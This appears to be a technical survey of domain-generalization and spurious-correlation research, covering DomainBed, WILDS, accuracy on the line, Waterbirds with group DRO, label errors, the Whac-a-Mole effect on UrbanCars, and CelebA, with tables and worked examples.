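DomainBed contains Colored MNIST and six other image datasets. Rotated MNIST has six domains, with digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. PACS has images of seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has photographs of animals taken by wildlife cameras at four locations. The other two, OfficeHome and DomainNet, have images of objects in several styles.

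The nine methods include ERM, IRM and four that match features across domains (DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD). Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG simulates the shift to a new domain during training.

For each dataset, DomainBed holds out one domain for testing, trains on the rest, and repeats this until every domain has been held out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each method with 20 random settings per test domain, then used each of the three selection rules described earlier to choose one of the resulting networks. A method can still look good because of a lucky random search, so they repeated the whole study three times with new settings, new starting weights and new data splits. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

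ERM beat the best published result on all four datasets for which they made the comparison. On PACS, for instance, it reached 85.7% against 84.5%, and on OfficeHome 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the reasons were a larger network, random changes to the training images (such as crops and color shifts), careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. The other methods could benefit from all of these too, so the fairer comparison is the one inside DomainBed. The figures are average accuracy in percent over the seven datasets:

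| Method | Selected on training domains | Selected by leaving one domain out | Selected on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

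No method beats ERM by more than a point in any column. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which runs a similar comparison of nine newer multimodal methods, attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious, claiming only that substantial improvements over ERM were hard to get on these datasets.

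### Why model selection decides the outcome

Much of the difference between the columns comes from Colored MNIST. When DomainBed tests on the reversed domain, where color agrees with the label only 10% of the time, a network that follows color scores about 10%. When it tests on either of the other two domains, the training data includes the reversed one. Color and label are then almost unrelated in the pooled images, so ERM learns shape, which is right 75% of the time. These three scores average 53.3%. With selection on the training domains, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, so it seems that all of them, including IRM, followed color when tested on the reversed domain.

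With selection on the test domain, ERM rose to 58.5% and IRM to 70.2%. IRM must get about 60% or more on the reversed domain to average 70.2%, so some of its random settings produced networks that mostly ignore color. But selection on validation images from the training domains can't find those networks, because a network that follows color scores higher on those images.

IRM's place in the ranking depends on Colored MNIST. With test-domain selection, IRM's average is slightly above ERM's, but over the other six datasets it is 1.8 points below.

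Selecting models by leaving out one training domain at a time lowered ERM's average by 3.2 points compared with selection on the training domains, even though it seems closer to testing on a new domain. Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of those points. It has only three domains, so with one hidden for testing and another for validation, the network trains on a single domain, where nothing in the data shows that color is unreliable.

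On Terra Incognita, using the test domain, a new camera location, to choose among 20 networks raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%. The best of the eight other methods reached 49.3% with selection on the training domains, so selecting on the test domain improved accuracy more than switching methods did. Test data may also influence results less visibly. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that a researcher could use test results to decide which range of settings to search, then follow DomainBed's protocol exactly.

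### A stronger version of ordinary training

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improved DomainBed's own ERM in *ERM++*. On many datasets, the validation score was still rising when the standard protocol ended training, so they trained until it stopped rising, then retrained on the training and validation data together. They also started from better pretrained weights, trained the new output layer briefly before changing the rest of the network, and averaged the network's parameters over the course of training.

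On five DomainBed datasets, ERM++ raised the average accuracy from the older ERM's 64.2% to 68.9% with the same type of network. The best combination of special methods built on the older ERM had reached 68.1%. One of those methods, DIWA, which averages the parameters of several trained networks, added 3.8 points to the older ERM but only 0.4 to ERM++.

How far this weakens the case for special methods depends on what counts as ordinary training. ERM++ uses parameter averaging, which other researchers had already published as a method for domain generalization, so it is partly a special method itself. But it uses domain annotations only to draw the same number of images from each domain at every step. Its better starting weights also complicate the comparison, and *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether recent methods have improved at all or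 have only benefited from stronger pretraining.

### WILDS and the hospital test

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of the datasets in their own benchmark were realistic. They wrote that someone who needs to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label a few cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic task, and Koh and colleagues included such a task in *WILDS*. Koh and colleagues chose the ten *WILDS* datasets with experts from each field and required that every shift cause a large drop in performance.

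The hospital dataset, Camelyon17, has 455,954 image patches of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The classifier has to decide whether a patch contains tumor. Koh and colleagues trained it on three hospitals, used a fourth for model selection and tested it on the fifth. Earlier work suggests that differences in staining are the main source of variation between hospitals, so a model could in principle learn from three hospitals to ignore the exact shade. ERM was 93.2% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital.

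Such a gap could also arise because the test hospital's patches are harder. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked by training a second model on a mix of data that included the test domain. On FMoW, the satellite images, this model was 48.6% accurate in the worst region, compared with 32.3% for the model that had only seen earlier years, so the later images were not too hard to learn. They also tested records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped had a weapon. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not help, so Koh and colleagues left the dataset out of WILDS.

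They then compared ERM with three special methods. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better. The iWildCam score gives rare animal species as much weight as common ones:

| Dataset | ERM without the shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
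| RxRx1, cell images from new experiments | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The Camelyon17 scores had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across repeated runs, which is too much variation to rank the methods reliably. IRM trailed ERM on iWildCam and RxRx1 by much more than such variation could explain. On the nine datasets other than CivilComments, only CORAL beat ERM, and only on iWildCam.

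CivilComments tests subpopulation shift. Models label online comments as toxic or not, and tend to treat the mere mention of some demographic groups as a sign of toxicity. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 14 points. CORAL and IRM also improved on ERM, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their code, which trained these two methods on more examples from the rare groups.

In WILDS, unlike in DomainBed, selecting models with validation data from separate domains worked at least as well as using data from the training domains. One likely reason is the number of domains. The iWildCam dataset in WILDS has 323 cameras, so a few held-out cameras resemble the test cameras about as much as the training cameras do. DomainBed includes datasets such as PACS, which has only four domains, and success on cartoons does not reliably predict success on sketches.

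### Accuracy on the line

The changes that helped ERM in DomainBed were mostly standard ways to raise accuracy on data like the training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that, across many models, plotting this accuracy against accuracy under shift gives points close to a rising line. The paper showed this for iWildCam, FMoW and variants of two standard image datasets, among others.

The line appears after a transformation called the probit, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The pattern holds if there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that, for every model $f$,

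$$\left|\,\text{probit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)) - a \cdot \text{probit}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f))\,\right| \le \epsilon .$$

With positive $a$, a model that is better on ordinary data is also better under shift.

If models rely on harmful spurious correlations, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift should not rise together, because using such a correlation raises the former and lowers the latter. Since the two do rise together on the benchmarks, many researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, concluded instead that the benchmarks are misspecified, because their test data do not contain the kind of shift that would expose the problem.

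### When a spurious correlation does harm

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains the idea more simply. The spurious correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

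A small example shows why "sufficiently" matters. Suppose a model sees two numbers, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a fixed strength, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The reliable cue has strength $c$ everywhere. The spurious cue has strength $s$ in training and $s'$ at test. The most accurate model in training weights the cues by their strengths, and its test accuracy satisfies

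$$\text{probit}(\text{acc}) = \frac{c^2 + s s'}{\sqrt{c^2 + s^2}} .$$

For a model that ignores the spurious cue, the probit of the accuracy is simply $c$. Reliance on the spurious cue therefore does harm only if the fraction is smaller than $c$. With $c = s = 1$, that means $s' < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$:

| Strength of the spurious cue at test | Accuracy using both cues | Accuracy using only the reliable cue |
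|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.41 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0 | 84.1 |

At a strength of 0.7, the shift is real and the first model loses accuracy, but it still does better than the model that a perfect invariance method would produce. ERM *should* win on such a benchmark. A large performance drop, which *WILDS* requires of its datasets, therefore does not prove that the condition holds.

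Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case with the same structure. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, but many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. If a second hospital also X-rays its patients after treatment, the tube remains a useful cue, and the model would score better on a test there by using it. The model would fail on untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis.

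Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and *WILDS*, and found that most showed accuracy on the line and so failed their criterion. PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 all show this pattern when scored on their full test sets. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already distinguished shifts in which test images look new from shifts in which a correlation changes, and found that PACS and VLCS mainly have the first kind. Colored MNIST meets the criterion by construction, provided the domain with the reversed correlation is used for testing. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that creators of new benchmarks look for events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

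### Harmful correlations inside the averages

A test set can also contain the problem in some of its images and hide it in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models per task and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then searched for the largest subset of test examples on which models with *higher* ordinary accuracy did *worse*, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

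| Test data | Examples | Largest subset with the reversed pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita (one location) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| VLCS (one photo collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 (hospital 5) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays (one hospital system) | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

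On Terra Incognita, the correlation is 0.89 over all the test images but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The subset has more partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the other images tend to show bobcats in daylight in the center of the frame. On the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

A search for subsets with a negative correlation will tend to find some by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the correlation on models they had not used in the search, and it remained negative. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Wrong labels might explain some of it, which is a bigger concern for 250 sketches than for 55,000 X-rays, because a better model would more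 often give the right answer to a mislabeled image and be marked wrong.

### Weak methods or missing problem

ERM's success may mean that the specialized methods don't work, or that the benchmarks don't contain the problem those methods are meant to solve. Each explanation holds for some of the datasets.

PACS fits the second explanation best. Whatever raises ordinary accuracy also helps on nearly all of its test images, so a method that removed every spurious correlation would gain little. A tie between ERM and IRM on PACS is therefore almost no evidence of how well IRM handles spurious correlations.

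But the methods also failed where the problem was certainly present. On Colored MNIST, IRM did no better than ERM when models were selected using data from the training domains. This is the relevant comparison because, in domain generalization, no test data is available for selecting a model.

Camelyon17 is harder to judge. If models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on two fifths of one hospital's patches, the dataset does contain the problem, but an average over all patches can't show whether CORAL or IRM did better than ERM on those patches. Comparing the methods on the subsets that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues released would be a more direct test.

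A benchmark described as "misspecified" can still be useful. A hospital that wants to know how accurate a classifier will be on its own patients should test it on a realistic sample of them, even if accuracy on that sample tracks ordinary test accuracy. If the old correlations mostly still hold there, ERM is the right choice, and the benchmark's results correctly favor it. But those results can't show that a model is free of spurious correlations. Researchers who keep only the datasets on which ordinary accuracy is misleading, however, will make special methods look more necessary than they are for most users.

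CivilComments is the one *WILDS* dataset where special methods clearly beat ERM. The researchers knew which correlation in the dataset was harmful, had annotations for it in the training data, and scored models on the group it hurt most. Group DRO uses those annotations directly. Sagawa and colleagues had developed it on image datasets, such as Waterbirds, that have the same three advantages.

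## Waterbirds: birds pasted onto land and water

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They wanted a dataset in which they knew the misleading feature, could control how strongly it correlated with the label, and could tell whether the two agreed in each image.

### How the images are made

The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a collection of photographs of 200 species. CUB has a mask for each photograph that marks which pixels belong to the bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of photographs of scenes. Sagawa and colleagues proceeded as follows:

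1. Label each species. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as grebes and mallards) are waterbirds, and all other species are landbirds.
2. Cut the bird out of its photograph with the mask.
3. Choose a background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds get a water background (ocean or natural lake) and 95% of landbirds get a land background (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). The remaining 5% of each get the other kind.
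4. Paste the bird onto the background.

The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The validation and test sets instead place half of each kind of bird on each background. Under the training set's 95% rule, only about 65 of the 5,794 test images would show waterbirds on land, and accuracy on that group would have a sampling error of about 6 points. Balancing the backgrounds gives roughly ten times as many such images and reduces the error to about 2 points.

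Sagawa and colleagues could do this because they generated the images themselves. They could not produce more pictures of the rarest group in CelebA. They also warn that the balanced validation set is unusual. Someone with a real application would probably hold back part of the skewed training data for validation, which would make tuning by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

### A classifier that sees only the background

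Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" otherwise. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the training images, or 95.0%, but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. On the balanced test set, it is right exactly half the time. Its average test accuracy would still be 95% under the usual method, which weights each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set.

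By comparison, a classifier that ignores the background and recognizes 90% of the birds in every group has an average accuracy 5 points lower but a worst-group accuracy 90 points higher.

Waterbirds has no random label flips like those that make color more predictive than digit shape in Colored MNIST, so a network that recognized every species would have a lower training loss than one that used the background. The background's advantage is that a network can learn it sooner. Consistent with this, after one pass through the training data, ERM had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy on the test set, close to the background-only classifier. After 300 passes, it had 97.3% and 60.0%.

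### The group DRO objective

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in some chosen set. The choice of set matters a great deal. If it contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, the model may end up preparing for cases that would never occur. Sagawa and colleagues use the set of all mixtures of the known groups. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss of model $\theta$ on group $g$, and let $q_g$ be that group's share of the mixture. The objective is

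$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

The worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, so the objective simplifies to

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta).$$

An obvious way to train this is to find the worst group at every step and update the model on that group alone. An earlier algorithm did so, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They return to the first form of the objective and adjust $q$ gradually:

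1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw one of its examples.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Take an ordinary training step on the example, with its size multiplied by $q_g$.

For example, suppose all four groups start at a weight of 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. The program samples a waterbird on land, and the loss is 2. That group's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, and after rescaling it is 0.29, while the other three groups have 0.24 each. If the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and at 0.1 for the other groups, then after ten samples from each group, waterbirds on land have 69% of the weight. As the model improves on these birds, their loss falls and another group's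 weight can catch up.

The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so they rely on experiments there.

### Why group DRO needed regularization

A large network can drive its loss close to zero on every one of the 4,795 training images. The average loss and the worst group's loss are then both close to zero, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve, even though the network still fails on new images.

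Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, a practice known as regularization. They tried two ways. One adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which pulls the parameters toward zero. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1. The other is early stopping, here after one pass through the data instead of 300. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent:

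| | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

Regularization greatly lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. A network that can't fit every example has to make errors somewhere, and under ERM they fall on the 56 waterbirds on land, where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO has to spread the errors across groups. Average test accuracy stayed between 93% and 98% in all six cases, so it would not have revealed the difference.

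The first row fits the explanation less well. Both networks had perfect training accuracy, yet group DRO scored 17 points higher on the test set. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly without regularization, which is true of CelebA, where the scores were identical, but not of Waterbirds. Networks that reach zero training loss can still differ on new images, and group DRO's weighting of the groups may have led training to a different network.

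Even with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added an estimate of each group's gap to its loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \left[ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right],$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant that they tuned. At $C = 2$, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training pushes the loss of the small group lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$ the correction went too far, and the larger groups suffered.

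### How much of the gain comes from balancing

A simpler remedy is to draw training images from each group equally often and minimize the ordinary average loss. Sagawa and colleagues tuned this balanced sampling, ERM and group DRO over the same penalties and stopping points, choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They also tuned $C$ for group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with balanced sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. Balancing alone accounts for 24 of the 28 points that group DRO gained over ERM, and the remaining 3.4 points are about twice the sampling error.

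The two methods differ much more on MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models tend to treat words like "never" as a sign of contradiction. Balanced sampling reached 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Balanced sampling fixes the group weights before training, regardless of how hard each group is to learn, whereas group DRO adjusts them as the losses change.

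For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights would give the same model as group DRO. For other losses there may be none. This can happen with just two examples and three possible models. One model has a loss of 0.6 on both examples, and the other two each have a loss of 0 on a different example and 1 on the other. Group DRO picks the first model because its worst loss is lowest. Minimizing a weighted average never picks it, because one example must have at least half the weight, and the model with a loss of 0 on that example averages at most 0.5, less than the first model's 0.6.

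### Three land birds with the wrong label

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported that Waterbirds contains mislabeled species and backgrounds. The wrong species labels probably come from the list of names used to define a waterbird. The list includes "tern", and a program that searches for those four letters also finds them in "Eastern" and "Western". This is harmless for the Western Gull and the Western Grebe, which are waterbirds, but it would mislabel CUB's Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee, which live on land.

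The number of training images labeled as waterbirds indicates that all three species have the wrong label. The waterbird list correctly includes 43 of CUB's 200 species, and CUB has almost the same number of training photographs of each species. With correct labels, about 1,031 of the 4,795 training images would be labeled as waterbirds. Mislabeling two other species as waterbirds would raise that to about 1,079, and mislabeling three would raise it to about 1,103. The actual number is 1,113. The random choice of validation images typically shifts these estimates by about 13, so the actual number fits three mislabeled species well, fits two poorly, and rules out zero.

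The same three labels appear in newer work. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to correct single facts in a model that answers questions about images. Its test set is modeled on Waterbirds and built from the original CUB photographs, and it lists the habitat of the towhee, the meadowlark and the wood pewee as "water".

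Their way of choosing images probably makes the problem worse. They had the model classify each bird as a land or water bird, kept the images where its answer differed from the label, and treated those answers as mistakes to correct. If the model correctly classifies a mislabeled towhee as a land bird, that counts as a mistake, and the edit teaches it the wrong answer. Of the 500 edits in their test, 190 involve a bird labeled "water" in front of a background without water, which is where one would expect to find mislabeled land birds.

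In Waterbirds, three of the 46 species labeled as waterbirds are landbirds, and they make up about 6.5% of the images with that label. A network that recognized every bird correctly and ignored the background would classify them as landbirds, so it would score about 93.5% on the worst group. Correcting the test labels would raise its score to 100%. But the same species are mislabeled in the training set, so a network can also learn to classify towhees as waterbirds. Such a network would score up to 6.5 points lower on corrected labels.

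An effect of this size can't explain ERM's 28-point deficit, but it is about twice group DRO's lead over balanced sampling, so it could change how the best methods rank. It might also favor methods that fit rare examples closely, since those would learn more of the wrong labels.

### Worst-group accuracy and reliance on the background

Waterbirds allows a more direct test of whether a network uses the background, because anyone with the masks can paste the same bird onto a different scene. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, did this for the whole test set and counted how many predictions changed. Alavi compared ERM and group DRO with a method called PEEL, which here trains on copies of the images with randomly chosen land or water backgrounds. All figures are percentages:

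| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Predictions changed by a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.7 | 86.0 | 74.1 | 95.9 | 13.1 |
| Group DRO | 97.8 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 94.4 | 9.6 |
| PEEL | 99.1 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 1.5 |

Group DRO cut the error on waterbirds on land almost in half, but a new background still changed nearly three quarters as many predictions as it did for ERM. Landbirds remained about 10 points easier to recognize on land than on water. The group DRO network still relied on the background, and its errors were spread more evenly over the groups. That is what its objective asks for. Nothing in the formula mentions the background or penalizes its use. A paper that reports a higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds therefore has not shown that its method makes networks ignore backgrounds. (Alavi didn't tune the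 methods separately, and this group DRO network scores below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, so a better-tuned one might rely on the background less.)

PEEL's remaining errors have little to do with the background. It was about 94% accurate on waterbirds and 99% accurate on landbirds, whether the background was land or water. The 6% error rate on waterbirds is close to the share of waterbirds that are mislabeled, although waterbirds could also be harder just because they are the rarer class. Either way, once a method is about equally accurate on both backgrounds, further gains in worst-group accuracy no longer measure robustness to backgrounds.

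For PEEL, Alavi could replace the backgrounds exactly by using the dataset's own recipe, an advantage that few applications offer. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy was 80.0%. The ERM baseline can also differ a lot between papers. Alavi's ERM network scored 74.1%, compared with 60.0% and 63.7% in the original paper, but it used a different training schedule and added random crops and flips, which Sagawa and colleagues had left out.

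Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues object more generally to methods that discard the background, partly because context is often useful. They add that a misleading feature can be on the object itself, such as a face, where no mask would separate it from the rest. Waterbirds is an easy case in both respects, because the background is uninformative by design on the test set and a mask can separate it cleanly from the bird.

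### UrbanCars and the Whac-a-Mole effect

Each Waterbirds image has one deliberately misleading feature, but real photographs may have several. In 2023 Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two at once. The task is to tell car models typical of cities from ones typical of the countryside. Each image shows a car on an urban or rural background, next to an object typical of one setting or the other, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car type, background and object.

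Li and colleagues found that methods which reduced a network's reliance on one feature often increased its reliance on the other. They named this after the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Alavi reran several methods on a rebuilt version of the dataset. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. The gaps in the table are the change in accuracy, in points, when the background, the object or both point to the wrong type of car:

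| | Accuracy on data like the training data | Gap, background misleads | Gap, object misleads | Gap, both mislead | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 92.2 | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2 |
| Group DRO | 95.0 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5 |

Just Train Twice nearly closed the background gap but widened the object gap by 6 points. That increase is not reliable evidence on its own, because the object gap varied by almost 5 points between runs. Group DRO narrowed all the gaps, but it had labels for both features and so trained on all eight groups. A researcher with labels only for the background would have concluded that Just Train Twice had almost completely solved the problem.

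ERM performed fairly well with one misleading feature and very poorly with two. When only the background is misleading, the object still supports the right answer, and Alavi's explanation of the Whac-a-Mole effect starts from this fact.

### When fixing one feature makes another worse

Alavi analyzes a simplified classifier that adds up evidence. The true feature adds its strength $s_c$ to the total, and each spurious feature $j$ adds its strength $s_j$ if it supports the right label or subtracts it if it supports the wrong one. The classifier is right when the total is positive. Correcting for a spurious feature, for instance by randomizing it in training, removes its term from the sum.

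Take a bird with strength 2, a background with strength 3 and a watermark with strength 2.5. The totals are:

| | Neither misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Background fixed | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Both fixed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At first the classifier labels images with a misleading watermark correctly, because the background outweighs the watermark. Fixing the background removes that support, and the total drops below zero. In general, fixing feature $j$ makes the classifier fail on a group if the feature supported the right answer there and the group's total was positive but no larger than $s_j$.

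The lowest total in each row still rises, however, from −3.5 to −0.5 and then to 2. In this model, fixing one more feature can hurt particular groups, but it can't lower worst-group accuracy over all combinations of features. Not every feature needs fixing, because the classifier is right on every group once $s_c$ exceeds the combined strength of the remaining spurious features.

Alavi tested these predictions on real photographs by adding a watermark to Waterbirds images. The background matched the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. With ERM, accuracy was 97.3% when only the watermark mismatched the label, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did. Randomizing the background in training lowered accuracy on images with only a mismatched watermark to 93.5%, and randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a mismatched background to 86.2%. These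 drops were many times larger than the variation between runs, so they are better evidence for the effect than the UrbanCars result. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.4% with the background randomized, 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and 98.2% with both.

The side effect can be much larger when there are more cues. Alavi also trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small images with eight artificial cues, such as a colored border or a patch in the corner. Randomizing four of the cues during training lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3%, on average, on images where only the other four could mislead the networks.

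In a version with four cues, the simplified model correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the significant changes in group accuracy. But groups that it predicted would stay the same lost 8.5 points, mostly when training randomized the last remaining cue. In those images, the network had misidentified the animal itself, but the cue had led it to the right label.

Waterbirds can't reveal any of this, because its four groups differ only in the type of bird and the background. A method that shifts a network from the background to some other misleading cue keeps its score unless that cue also misleads the network on the test images. Still, at least in Alavi's model, correcting the network's reliance on the background improves worst-case performance.

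Adding more cues to the benchmark creates a problem for group DRO because it needs training examples from every group. In Waterbirds, with a 95% match, 5% of each class has a misleading background. In UrbanCars, if the two cues vary independently, both mislead in 0.25% of each class, or about 10 of 4,000 images. With four such cues, the expected number of images in which all four mislead is 0.025. On the four-cue cats and dogs, group DRO reached 34.4% on the worst group, compared with 70.9% for training that randomized all four cues.

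## CelebA: hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs

Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO, their method of training for the worst group, on CelebA, a second image dataset. CelebA consists of real photographs, and its misleading pattern was already in them rather than pasted in. Very few of the blond people are men, and networks trained with ERM misclassify most of those men.

### From describing faces to testing robustness

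*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of some ten thousand celebrities. It was built to train networks that describe faces, which can help with searching photo collections and checking identities. A professional labeling company marked each photograph for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses, a pointy nose, blond hair and being male. The researchers measured their system's accuracy on each attribute over all the test images, and it reached 95% on blond hair.

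Sagawa and colleagues kept the images and the official split, and chose two of the 40 attributes. Blond hair became the label and gender the spurious feature. The 162,770 training images then fall into four groups:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

The group sizes in *ExMap* (2024) show that the validation and test sets have nearly the same mix of groups as the training set. CelebA therefore involves no real shift between training and testing. It is a robustness benchmark only because models are scored on worst-group accuracy.

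### A lopsided correlation

In the training set, 94% of the blond people are women, while the others are split almost evenly, 52% women and 48% men. A classifier that labeled every man "not blond" and made no other mistakes would be wrong only on the 1,387 images of blond men, which are 0.85% of the set. Its average accuracy would be 99.1%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Gender is nevertheless a poor shortcut on its own. Only 24% of the women are blond, so someone who knew a person's gender and nothing else should guess "not blond" for women and men alike. The group counts in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, allow the same calculation for the other common datasets. The figures are training accuracy in percent:

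| | Always guess the commonest label | Best rule using only the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8 | 95.0 |
| CelebA | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| CivilComments | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| MultiNLI | 33.4 | 38.1 |

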